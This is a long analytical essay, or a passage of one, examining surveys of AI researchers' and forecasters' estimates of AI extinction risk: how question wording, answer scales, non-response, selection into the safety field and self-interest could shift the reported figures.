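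Neither form is obviously better, and respondents misread both. Some people asked for a number of years typed a date such as 2033, and some wrote "never", which the team entered as 100 million years. Altogether, 196 people gave probabilities that fell over time, although the chance that something has happened by a given date cannot fall. Seven of them, who were asked about set years, gave figures that added up to 100%, as though the years were mutually exclusive options. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) used both forms to survey researchers and the public about when AI will have subjective experiences. It had a similar problem with set probabilities and left out answers of 9,999 or more in one analysis.

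The XPT and LEAP ask for the probability of catastrophe by set years, the form of question that produces later forecasts for HLMI. In mid-2026, LEAP's median expert gave a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 if progress is rapid. If catastrophe forecasts behaved like HLMI forecasts, and asking for years instead halved the wait, the median expert would reach 5% by about 2038. This is only an analogy, but LEAP could test it by asking each half of its panel a different form of the question. A co-author of the panel's first report said in late 2025 that LEAP was including tests of framing and would publish more about them.

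The gap between tasks and occupations is much larger and harder to interpret. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. The dates for a 10% chance were only ten years apart, 2027 and 2037. In the 2022 survey, the gap at 50% was wider, with dates of 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations.

The questions about tasks and occupations differed in more than one way. Only respondents asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents asked about occupations first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation likely to be among the last replaced. Thinking in detail about a surgeon's work may lead people to give later dates. After testing the questions on people, Grace and colleagues also suspect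 that some respondents assume that occupations involve physical work and tasks don't, or estimate when employers will adopt the machines even though they are told not to.

AI Impacts could separate these explanations by putting the same assumption in front of both questions and asking some respondents about all occupations without the warm-up. If the dates stayed decades apart, respondents would probably be seeing two different events. The gap matters when converting ESPAI's 5%, which assumes that HLMI will exist, into a risk for this century, because the chance that such machines arrive by 2100 is above one half with the tasks wording and below one half with the occupations wording.

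Some changes of wording make no visible difference. In 2023 the team asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, giving some respondents an older definition and others an updated one that added work on bias in AI models to its examples. The average answers differed by 0.03 standard deviations, well within chance. With 1,329 respondents in roughly equal groups, a difference larger than about 0.14 standard deviations would be hard to reconcile with the data. But the test changed only one example in a list, and respondents chose from a few verbal options, so we can infer little from it about how steady numerical estimates of extinction risk are.

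### What researchers worry about when nobody mentions extinction

A survey can also ask an open question that doesn't mention existential risk. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report that their team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes sorting the 3,718 answers by hand. Malicious use was the most common, at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9% and misinformation at 8.8%.

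The 3% depends partly on how Karanam defined the categories. Existential risk accounts for 3.4% of answers in the full table, but the table lists "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately, and ESPAI's question would count at least the permanent and severe cases of disempowerment. The table's percentages add up to well over 100, so some answers must fall under several categories. The three categories together cover at most 8.4% of answers, which is still a small minority.

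This 3% is a share of people, while ESPAI's 5% is a probability, so their closeness doesn't show that the two surveys roughly agree. Nor does the 3% show that researchers don't believe in the danger. An open question measures salience, meaning which worry comes to mind first and seems most pressing. If 100 researchers each gave extinction a 5% chance and thought that AI-made misinformation was certain to do harm, all 100 might name misinformation, and none would name existential risk. Another researcher might put extinction at 1% and still name it, because nothing else would be as bad.

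When Grace and colleagues asked ESPAI's respondents how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years, 86% said that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest share for any scenario. Yet the median respondent gave extinction or a similar outcome at least a 5% chance. Karanam doesn't treat the open answers as forecasts, and says they are useful for showing how researchers currently perceive risk. They do show that few of ESPAI's respondents would have raised the question of extinction themselves. People who have to put a figure on something they rarely think about are likely to rely heavily on the answer scale they are given.

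Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objects to that kind of prompting and declined to answer ESPAI's 2023 questions after reading them. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he says that many of the questions come from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some require respondents to assume that HLMI will be built, which not every researcher accepts, and he argues that almost any answer to those could be used to support an alarming conclusion. He would prefer careful analysis of each risk, and doubts that most respondents do this. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and regretted it, complains in the same article that the questions never specify how extinction would happen.

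Grace replied in the article that it's important to know whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question. AI Impacts later added that half the respondents answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw extinction mentioned even as an example. It also said that the direct extinction question came at the end.

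The assumption that HLMI will exist probably doesn't explain the 5%, because ESPAI's direct extinction questions don't contain it and their medians were no lower. Van Erven's remedy might not lower the figures either, since respondents gave a higher average when the question named loss of control as the cause. Dietterich's broader complaint, that asking about extinction makes it seem a serious possibility, is harder to dismiss, because every version of the question mentions extinction. The ESPAI team randomly chose which respondents answered the questions about everyday harms, so anyone with the individual answers can check whether those people later gave lower probabilities of extinction than the others. If they did, part of the 5% would come from what respondents had just been thinking about.

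### A scale test for AI experts

The most useful missing experiment would change the answer scale and the examples separately, with AI researchers as respondents. It needs four randomly formed groups:

| | No examples | Examples of rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | ESPAI's format | Percentages, with lightning at 0.0003% |
| Odds ("1 in X") | Odds alone | The format of the graduates' follow-up |

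Comparing the rows shows the effect of the scale, and comparing the columns shows the effect of the examples. If the scale matters only when examples accompany it, the rows will differ only in the column with examples. All four groups should have a box for "impossible", since zero can't be written as 1 in X.

The analysis should use logarithms, which turn each factor of ten into one step, so that 10% becomes −1, 1% becomes −2 and one in a million becomes −6. Ordinary averages hide changes among low answers. For example, suppose five hypothetical researchers answer 50%, 5%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% on the percentage scale. If the first two gave the same answers in odds and the other three gave answers a thousand times lower, the ordinary average would barely move, from 11.2% to 11.0%, but the average of the logarithms would fall by 1.8, which is a 63-fold drop in the geometric mean. Both results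 are worth reporting, because a policy analyst who cares about the average risk can ignore a change among people who already thought the risk was tiny, but someone quoting a median may not be able to.

The number of researchers needed depends on how much they disagree and how small a shift the test should catch. In the XPT, leaving out seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of estimates of AI extinction by 2100 ran from about 0.0001% to 37%. On a logarithmic scale, if the estimates follow a bell curve, that range implies a standard deviation of about 1.7 orders of magnitude, so 2 is a cautious assumption. A shift of half an order, roughly the size of the one among Slovic and Monahan's students, would turn 5% into 1.6%. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual one-in-twenty threshold, each arm of a comparison needs

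2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2² / 0.5² ≈ 250 people.

The 1.96 comes from the one-in-twenty threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Since every respondent counts towards both comparisons, 500 people, or 125 in each of the four groups, are enough to test the effects of the scale and the examples. Testing whether the scale matters more when examples are present takes about 2,000 people for a difference of the same size. ESPAI had 2,778 respondents in 2023, enough for either test. Splitting LEAP's 339 experts in half could reveal a shift of about fourfold or more.

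The most alarming possibility, a drop of several orders of magnitude, would be far easier to detect than smaller effects, which need large samples. If presenting odds with examples lowered experts' answers by three orders of magnitude, fewer than ten people in each group would probably reveal it, and even the XPT's thirty or so AI specialists would have been enough.

To help identify the better version of the question, the survey software could show each respondent their answer on the other scale and let them change it. Someone who wrote 5% would see "1 in 20", and someone who wrote 1 in 30 million would see "0.0000033%". If most of the people who revise move towards the same range, that range is probably closer to what they believe than either group's original answers. If nobody changes their answer, the two groups' answers are incompatible and equally firm.

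### When the versions disagree

If two versions of a question get different answers, at least one answer is inaccurate, but the gap doesn't show which. The lower answer isn't more likely to be right just because it is lower. Giving respondents examples of rare events may correct a habit of thinking in whole percentages, or it may pull their answers towards the probabilities of those events. Grace and colleagues treat large framing effects as evidence that even the combined answers to a particular question are not an accurate guide.

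Averaging the answers from the different versions doesn't remove the problem, because the result depends on the kind of average. The ordinary average of the graduates' 5% and 1 in 15 million is 2.5%. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, is about 0.006%, or 1 in 17,000. Equal weighting is easier to defend for 17 and 34 years, because most ways of combining them give a result in the twenties. Even there it is a convention, and a reader should see both numbers.

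Conclusions that hold under every version of the question are safer than any single figure. In 2023 the later of the two HLMI forecasts, 34 years, was still earlier than the combined 37 years from the 2022 survey, so Grace and colleagues could say that respondents expected HLMI sooner without knowing which form of the question was right. Similarly, the students' ranking of patients stayed the same when the scale changed. Rankings of risks and changes over time therefore deserve more trust than levels, provided that everyone answers on the same scale.

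Someone using a survey's estimate to make a decision can work out how large a wording effect would have to be to change that decision. Suppose a safety rule is justified if the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 is above 0.1%. The XPT's AI specialists put the chance at 3%, which would have to fall thirtyfold to change the decision. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% would have to fall less than fourfold. Slovic and Monahan's students' estimates fell by a factor of 3.7 when the answer scale included a few more small options. The same drop would leave the specialists at 0.8%, still well above the threshold, and the superforecasters at 0.10%, almost exactly on it.

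## Working out how much depends on who was asked

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues emailed the ESPAI questionnaire to 18,459 working addresses, and 2,778 people (15%) responded. Of those, 38% gave at least a 10% chance that HLMI would turn out "extremely bad" for humanity. We don't know what the other 15,681 researchers think, but we can calculate how much their answers could have changed the 38% figure.

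If none of the non-respondents would have given 10% or more, the share among everyone invited would be 0.15 × 38%, or about 6%. If all of them would have, it would be that 6% plus the missing 85%, or 91%. The width of this range equals the non-response rate, whatever the number of respondents. O'Donovan and colleagues believe theirs is the largest survey of AI researchers ever, and Karanam adds that the respondents came from over 90 countries. But AI Impacts, which runs the rival survey, puts the response rate of O'Donovan's survey at 4%. In that survey, 3% of respondents named existential risk as their main worry, so the share among everyone contacted could be anywhere from 0.1% to 96%.

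These bounds apply only to people on the mailing list. The ESPAI team collected about 21,800 names from papers published at six AI venues in 2022 and found email addresses for 92% of them, though some of the addresses no longer worked. An engineer who builds AI systems at a company and never publishes could not have been invited.

### How much likelier worried researchers were to respond

Neither end of the range is plausible, since each requires all 15,681 people who didn't respond to fall on the same side of the 10% threshold. A more useful approach is to estimate the share under different assumptions about how much likelier worried researchers, meaning those who would give at least 10%, were to respond than others. If they were *r* times as likely, the odds that a respondent is worried are *r* times the odds for everyone invited. The respondents' odds were 38 to 62, so dividing by *r*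 gives the odds for the whole group. If *r* is 2, those odds are 19 to 62, and the share of worried researchers is 19/81, or about 23%.

| Worried researchers' chance of responding, relative to others | Share of everyone invited who would give at least 10% |
|---|---|
| Half as likely | 55% |
| Equally likely | 38% |
| 1.5 times | 29% |
| Twice | 23% |
| Three times | 17% |
| Five times | 11% |

The team tried to keep this ratio close to one. Their invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. They offered $50 for a survey that took a median of 16 minutes, after a pilot in which people offered money responded at a substantially higher rate than people who weren't. They also sent an advance notice and several reminders. Money and reminders help because they bring in people who don't care much about the subject.

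Some recipients could still have guessed the survey's subject, because the emails named some of the organisers and linked to earlier rounds. In 2022 Katja Grace had sent small batches of invitations under different logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone. The response rate was 8 or 9% whichever logos she used, although she was also changing other parts of the email. Of the people who started the survey, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit because of the extinction questions.

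Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on 369 people who responded and 589 who didn't. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average invitee, women 66%, people with at least 1,000 citations 69%, and people in Asia 84%. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, found a similar tilt in a 2019 survey of AI researchers, where respondents had less-cited work than non-respondents and were more likely to be academics. After the 2016 round of ESPAI, the organisers had compared respondents with a random set of non-respondents and found them much alike, according to the discussion of *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*

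These imbalances seem to matter little for the 5% median. Industry and academic researchers both had medians of 5% on the extinction questions, so giving industry more weight would not change the median. People who took their first degree in Asia had a median of 10%, so including more of them would raise the estimate. Women expected less extreme outcomes in either direction, but they made up only about a tenth of the list. If their average estimate were five points lower than men's, correcting for the missing women would lower the overall mean by less than 0.2 points.

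Demographic checks can't detect the bias that critics worry about most, which is that researchers who care about extinction may be more likely to respond than others of the same age, with the same employer and citation count. A small bias of this kind could change the headline median. On the HLMI question, 57.8% of respondents gave the extremely bad outcome at least 5% (odds of 1.37 to 1). If people who held that view were more than 1.37 times as likely to respond as others, most of the researchers invited would have given less than 5%. Response rates differed by more than that between industry researchers and the average invitee. The claim that the typical AI researcher gives at least 5% is therefore fragile. The claim that a sizeable minority gives at least 10% holds up much better, since the minority would still be 17% if worried researchers had been three times as likely to respond.

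Some people do refuse to take part because of their opinions. Thomas Dietterich did, according to Scientific American, and AI Impacts knows of a few others. In the 2024 round, the organisers gave non-respondents a link to explain themselves. Of tens of thousands, twelve did, and two of those said they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research. If 10% of the 2023 non-respondents had refused because they thought the risk negligible, and the rest resembled the respondents, 53% of everyone invited would still put the risk at 5% or more. That share would drop below half if sceptical refusals reached about 16% of non-respondents. Two in twelve is 17%, but twelve volunteers can't show whether the true share is above or below 16%.

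AI Impacts suggests paying some people much more than $50 and measuring the effect. Suppose that $50 brings responses from 15% of invitees, of whom 38% give at least 10%, and that $200 brings responses from 30%, of whom 32% do. The larger payment has then recruited an extra 15% of invitees, and the share of them who give at least 10% is

(0.30 × 32% − 0.15 × 38%) / 0.15 = 26%.

People who respond only for the larger sum are probably more like those who never respond, so 26% would be a better guess for the remaining 70% than 38%. If the answers stayed at 38% while the response rate doubled, the missing people would be much less of a concern. The $50 pilot was an experiment of this kind, but the team soon offered the money to the unpaid group as well, leaving little time to compare the two.

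### The main surveys side by side

The surveys differ much more in whom they asked than in their response rates. ESPAI went to authors at two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2016 and 2022, and to authors at six venues in 2023. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues wrote to authors at the same two conferences and to the 2016 respondents. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk surveyed its attendees, who were leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related work, and 59 of them agreed to make their answers public. A month later, the audience at the Harvard event answered before and after the talk.

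| Who answered | Event | Date | People | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, two conferences | "Extremely bad" effect of HLMI, assuming it exists | 2016 | 352 in the whole survey | 5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, same two conferences | Nearly the same | 2019–20 | 373 | 2% |
| ESPAI, same two conferences | As in 2016 | 2022 | 559 | 5% |
| ESPAI, six venues | As in 2016 | October 2023 | 2,704 | 5% |
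| ESPAI, six venues | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI within 100 years | October 2023 | 655 | 5% |
| XPT, AI specialists | Extinction from AI by 2100 | June–October 2022 | About 30 | 3% |
| XPT, superforecasters | Extinction from AI by 2100 | June–October 2022 | About 90 | 0.38% |
| AI safety leaders | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | February 2026 | 59 | 25% |
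| Harvard audience, before the talk | Extinction or severe disempowerment if AI development goes on unimpeded | March 2026 | 89 | 40–60% band |

The newest evidence on researchers in general doesn't fit into the table. In mid-2026, AI Impacts still listed the results of its 2024 round as forthcoming. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (the most advanced systems). That is a view about policy, which a person could hold whether they put the chance of extinction at 2% or 40%.

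### Splitting a gap into population, question and date

Two figures in the table can differ because different people answered, because they answered different questions, or because they answered at different times. To isolate one of these causes, a reader needs pairs of surveys that match on the other two. The 5% from ESPAI's 2023 respondents is about 13 times the superforecasters' 0.38%, and a reader can break down this gap step by step using the surveys in between.

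| Step | Medians | Factor | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters to XPT AI specialists | 0.38% to 3% | 7.9 | Population only |
| XPT AI specialists to ESPAI, 2022 | 3% to 5% | 1.7 | Mostly the question, which adds disempowerment and drops the deadline |
| ESPAI, 2022 to 2023 | 5% to 5% | 1.0 | Mostly the date |

The factors multiply to about 13. On a logarithmic scale, where the steps add, the change of population accounts for about 80% of the gap. The middle step is confounded because the XPT's AI specialists and ESPAI's conference authors are different people. Both projects used percentages, so the chain can't measure how much the answer scale contributes to all of these figures. A different route between the same two surveys could also give somewhat different factors, because a change of wording may affect one group more than another.

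The effect of the survey date is the hardest to isolate. Among authors from the same two conferences, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2% in 2019 and 5% in 2022. It seems unlikely that researchers became less worried and then more worried again. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues changed the definition of HLMI for most respondents, from machines that do every task to machines that do more than 90% of economically relevant ones. They also combined each person's five probabilities into an average rating from very bad to very good, and found no statistically significant change since 2016. A difference between 2% and 5% is therefore about what to expect from chance and small changes in procedure.

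The median can also stay the same when answers change. Between 2022 and 2023 it stayed at 5%, but the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Widening the survey from two venues to six probably didn't cause this, because the 2023 respondents from the original two conferences held much the same views as everyone else. On ESPAI's direct extinction question, however, the mean barely changed, so whether researchers became less worried depends on which question one looks at.

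The cleanest way to isolate the effect of the survey date is to ask the same people again. Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 respondents from 2016 and could match the answers of 49. The year by which these people gave HLMI a 50% chance moved from 2062 to 2076, while two separate samples from the same conferences gave 2058 in 2016 and 2060 in 2019. With only 49 people, the fourteen-year shift could easily be chance. Repeat surveys also suffer from non-response. Only 24% of the original respondents took part again, and those who had studied in Asia were less likely to.

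The safety leaders' 25% is five times the median on ESPAI's 100-year question, which is the closest match in the table. The safety leaders' question covered all causes, and if AI's share of the risk were two-thirds, as in LEAP's rapid-progress scenario, their figure for AI alone would be about 17%, or 3.3 times the ESPAI median. More than two years also passed between the surveys, and researchers may have become more worried in that time. In 2023, 35% of ESPAI's respondents said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about the future. Sandle's 2026 figure of more than half came from a different question, but the increase suggests that worry has grown. If the typical researcher's estimate had doubled to 10% by 2026, the remaining gap would be a factor of 1.7. So the difference in who was asked accounts for a factor of between 1.7 and 5, and a new ESPAI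 round with the same wording would narrow that range more than further analysis of the old rounds.

The ratio also depends on whether one compares means or medians. The leaders' mean was 34%, only 2.4 times the 14.4% mean on ESPAI's 100-year question, because a minority of very high answers raise ESPAI's mean but barely affect its median.

### How worried people end up in AI safety

None of the 59 safety leaders gave a probability below 5%, whereas 42% of ESPAI's 2023 respondents gave the extremely bad outcome less than 5%. This difference could exist even if the leaders know nothing that other researchers don't.

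Suppose 1,000 students finish degrees in machine learning. One hundred of them put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20%, and the other 900 put it at 2%. Of the worried students, 30% take jobs in AI safety, and of the others, 1% do. The safety field then has 39 people, of whom 30 are worried, and its median estimate is 20%. The remaining 961 have a median of 2%. A survey of the two fields would find a tenfold gap between "safety experts" and "AI researchers", even though nobody has changed their mind or learned anything since graduating. Selection also lowers estimates among the AI researchers, since the 961 include few people who were frightened enough to avoid building AI.

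The choice of whom to invite can also skew a survey's results. Critics of the summit survey pointed out that the organisers invited people who largely shared one outlook within AI safety. An older survey ran into a similar problem. It went to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and elsewhere, and 44 responded, according to AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys*. In the discussion of *Existential risk from AI survey results*, one reader was puzzled that the estimates were so much higher than those from similar groups, and suspected that people with high estimates were overrepresented. The survey's author suggested that respondents may also have been influenced by an online debate about the survey, or by knowing that the author thought the risk was high.

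Safety leaders may instead give higher estimates because studying the problem makes people more worried, in which case their figure deserves extra weight. ESPAI partly tests this, because it asked respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median of 9% on the extinction questions, and those who had thought "a little" or "very little" gave 5%. On the HLMI question, both groups gave the extremely bad outcome a median of 5%. The difference on the extinction questions could mean that thinking raises estimates or that worried people think more, but it is far smaller than the difference between ESPAI's respondents and the safety leaders.

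One table in the preprint makes the effect of prior thought look enormous, probably because two of its cells are swapped. It reports that 34% of the 621 people who had thought little, and 71% of the 1,113 who had thought a lot, gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of more than 10%. Together, that would be about 1,000 people. But only about 1,030 respondents in the whole survey gave at least 10%, so hardly any of the 970 or so in between could have done so. If the 71% should be 41%, a figure that appears elsewhere in the same table, the share among those in between is about 37%, which falls between the shares for the other two groups.

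The breakdown also helps with the non-response problem. Respondents who had barely thought about the subject probably didn't take part because they cared about it, and their median was still 5%. About 10.3% of respondents said they had thought about it "a great deal", which AI Impacts treats as a rough upper limit on the share who work on AI safety. Even if all of them gave the extremely bad outcome at least 5% and were removed, 53% of the remaining respondents would still have given it at least 5%. An influx of safety researchers therefore can't explain the overall median. But those who had thought little are also the most likely to be swayed by the wording and the answer scale, so their 5% is weak evidence of a settled belief.

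To separate learning from selection, a survey would have to start before people choose their jobs. Researchers could ask doctoral students for their estimates when they start and again five years later. If those who went into safety had been more worried from the start, that would be selection. If their estimates rose only after they entered the field, they would have learned something or absorbed their colleagues' views, and comparing their reasons at the two dates might help show which.

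### Four months of debate in the XPT

The XPT offers some evidence on whether the groups disagree because one side hasn't heard some of the arguments. Its AI specialists and superforecasters answered the same questions at the same time, first alone, then in teams from their own group, and then in mixed teams, where each side could read and reply to the other's reasoning. The organisers offered rewards for persuading others as well as for forecasting. After four months, the specialists' median for extinction from AI by 2100 was still eight times the superforecasters', and the organisers reported very little convergence.

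Estimates rose after a shorter event at Harvard, where Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for about 13 minutes and then took questions from a moderator and the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares co-wrote, reports that the mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 people who had heard little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and the other eight didn't change theirs. People may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, and the results cover only about half of the 180 attendees. Still, one would expect this pattern if new arguments mostly change the views of people who haven't heard them before. The XPT's participants had months to hear the arguments, and by the end further exposure could change little.

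Disagreement about when AGI will arrive explains only a little of the XPT gap. When participants in the follow-up survey had to assume AGI by 2070, the gap shrank from ninefold to sixfold, so most of it concerns what happens after such systems exist. LEAP's panelists may be divided in a similar way. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, optimists and pessimists on the 2026 panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because it leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, and some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. Participants can't settle that question by looking something up, which may be why debate changes so few of their minds.

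In theory, two people who start with the same assumptions and share all their evidence should agree. The superforecasters and specialists didn't, so they probably started from different assumptions or weighed the same evidence differently. They plausibly disagreed about how much weight to give arguments about unprecedented machines compared with humanity's record of surviving every earlier technology. Both groups may also have had little reason to change their forecasts, since nobody will score forecasts for 2100 in time to affect the forecasters' reputations.

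The gap doesn't seem to come from which AI specialists signed up for a tournament about existential risk. ESPAI's much larger group of conference authors gave 5% on a broader question in the same year, so the XPT's 3% doesn't look inflated compared with the wider field. Selection into AI research itself could still affect both figures.

Because the two groups' forecasts stayed apart, any single figure for the whole tournament would depend on how many people from each group took part. If every participant gave their group's median, a pool of 30 specialists and 90 superforecasters would have a median of 0.38%, while a pool of 90 specialists and 30 superforecasters would have a median of 3%. Even if the groups get equal weight, the result depends on the type of average, since the arithmetic mean of the two medians is 1.7% and the geometric mean is 1.1%. A reader who wants to give one group more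 weight needs a reason independent of the disputed forecasts, such as the two groups' records on questions that have since resolved.

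## Looking for self-interest in the answers

People who want to discount a group's estimates often point to what its members gain from them. In September 2026 critics did this to a post by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. He had put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%, the estimate that Shendruk criticised. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that some readers took the post, which came weeks before a stock-market listing that could value the company at $2 trillion, for a disastrous blunder and others for calculated fear marketing. The two groups disagreed about whether a high figure hurts or helps Anthropic.

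### Interests and the direction each one pushes

Most of the people who answer these surveys have some stake in the result, and most of the stakes pull both ways.

| Who answers | What pushes the figure up | What pushes it down |
|---|---|---|
| Company staff with equity | A dangerous product sounds powerful to investors; costly rules may hurt smaller rivals more | Fear of regulation and public backlash; the discomfort of thinking one's own work dangerous |
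| Safety researchers who depend on grants | Funders pay for work on dangers they believe in | A wish to look sober to other researchers and to officials |
| Academics who compete with companies | A danger that companies can't manage is an argument for public money and independent oversight | Fear of ridicule or lost funding; a wish to deflate rivals' claims |
| Public figures | A high figure already on record | A low figure already on record |

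The publicity argument has supporters across the political spectrum. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that a machine able to destroy everyone also looks worth a huge share of society's resources. According to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026), David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to obtain regulation that would sideline its competitors. The same article quotes the academic Gary Marcus, who calls the companies' talk of slowing down "pre-IPO marketing" meant to calm a public backlash.

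Public figures have a stake in keeping their stated views consistent. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) includes estimates from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the risk at 99.99%, and the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who says that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Either would attract attention if he changed his estimate to 20%. LeCun has also founded an AI company, so he belongs in two rows of the table.

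Once an analyst has written down the expected direction, simple arithmetic gives how far a result should shift a suspicion. Suppose a reader thinks it 50% likely that equity distorts what company staff say in public. The reader decides in advance that, if it does, their public figures have an 80% chance of coming out above their anonymous ones, and that otherwise the chance is 50%. If the public figures do come out higher, the reader's belief should rise to

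0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 62%.

If they come out lower, it should fall to 29%. A reader who would have blamed equity either way has learned nothing and should stay at 50%.

The written prediction should also say whether it covers public statements or anonymous answers. One researcher's anonymous answer can't move a share price, so the publicity motive applies to posts and interviews but hardly at all to an anonymous survey. Self-interest can still distort an anonymous answer if it has already biased what the researcher believes.

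### Why a gap between groups doesn't prove a motive

If company staff and academics answer differently, the main explanation other than self-interest is that the staff know more. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that the big labs work with models weeks before the public does, and see early training data for later models months ahead.

To separate knowledge from money, a survey needs people who have the stake without the knowledge, or the knowledge without the stake. Here is an invented example, with average estimates of the same event:

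| | Works with unreleased models | Doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Holds company equity | Lab researchers, 20% | Lab sales staff, 11% |
| Holds none | Government testers, 18% | Academics, 10% |

Comparing only lab researchers with academics shows a ten-point gap but doesn't explain it. Comparing all four groups shows that working with the models adds eight or nine points and equity adds one or two. If the testers had said 11% and the sales staff 18%, the results would have suggested that equity explained most of the same ten-point gap. Even the four-group comparison doesn't account for people choosing these jobs partly because of what they already believed.

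Two studies by Severin Field show how hard it is to find a motive in ordinary survey data. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, after emailing about 1,090 people. They rated their familiarity with technical terms and their agreement with statements about risk. One of the terms was "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. (Field also writes that only 21% "had heard of" the term, which can't be right, because 37% knew at least a little about it.)

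The least concerned experts were the least familiar with AI safety terms. Among experts who knew "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from rejecting it.

Self-interest could also explain the pattern. Researchers whose careers depend on building AI have little reason to look for arguments that their work is dangerous, so their ignorance could itself be motivated. Meanwhile, many of the people who know the term well are paid to work on the problem it names. The pattern could also arise without ignorance or self-interest, because people rarely learn the vocabulary of a field they think is mistaken. People who can define the technical terms of astrology probably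 believe in it more than average, but we wouldn't conclude that sceptics reject it because they know too little about it.

The data don't show which of these readings is right. The correlation between knowing "instrumental convergence" and agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion (0.23 squared). A handful of people may be responsible for most of the correlation. Every average that Field gives for safety researchers is a whole number of sevenths (1.57, 1.29, 4.71), which suggests that there were seven of them. They averaged 1.57 on the five-point "overstated" scale, while everyone else averaged about 3.3. If they also averaged 3.5 on the 0-to-4 familiarity scale and the others averaged 1.2, which would fit the published percentages, the difference between the two groups would produce a correlation of about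 −0.19 on its own, even if familiarity made no difference to anybody else.

Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the ERA fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the survey. Survey organisers have interests too, and they influence who gets invited.

Field ran one experiment that bears on the theory that sceptics merely haven't heard the arguments. Each participant read a short passage chosen at random, either one of three warnings about advanced technology or a WIRED article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions barely changed, whichever passage people read. This is some evidence against the theory, though five minutes of reading is little exposure to the arguments.

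The survey shows no sign that working in industry lowers concern. Industry staff averaged 3.57 on the "overstated" statement and academics 3.27, but with about 14 industry respondents, the gap is smaller than its standard error. Industry staff also disagreed more than academics did with the claim that safety work slows progress and wastes time. This is the opposite of what one would expect from people protecting their product, though that gap could also be chance.

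### Company and academic researchers in interviews

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, after inviting 182. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, and nine were academics. The interviews mainly covered whether AI will take over AI research and improve itself at an accelerating rate. Twenty of the 25 considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to this automation, while academics more often saw major obstacles.

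Participants offered their own explanations. A former company researcher said that people inside the labs had watched confident objections fail one after another. This explanation credits lab staff with better knowledge, and it comes from someone who no longer draws a lab salary, although former staff may still own shares. Sceptics replied that the labs answer to investors and so have reason to exaggerate. A startup founder said the labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year". Others pointed to selection, saying that "deep believers" leave universities for the companies.

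Academics also face pressures. A PhD student said that anyone who raises these scenarios in a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A company researcher believed that academics can't discuss them for fear of losing funding, and a professor said scepticism is part of the culture, because people who don't criticise seem not to know enough. Academics' low estimates might therefore reflect better judgement of long-run obstacles, or caution about reputation.

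The company side of this divide suggests a bias that neither Sacks nor Marcus describes. Company staff gain from believing that their systems will soon be extremely capable. Anyone who believes that will also tend to think catastrophe is more likely, because weak systems can't seize power. Self-interest could therefore raise their risk estimates even if they never wished to frighten anyone.

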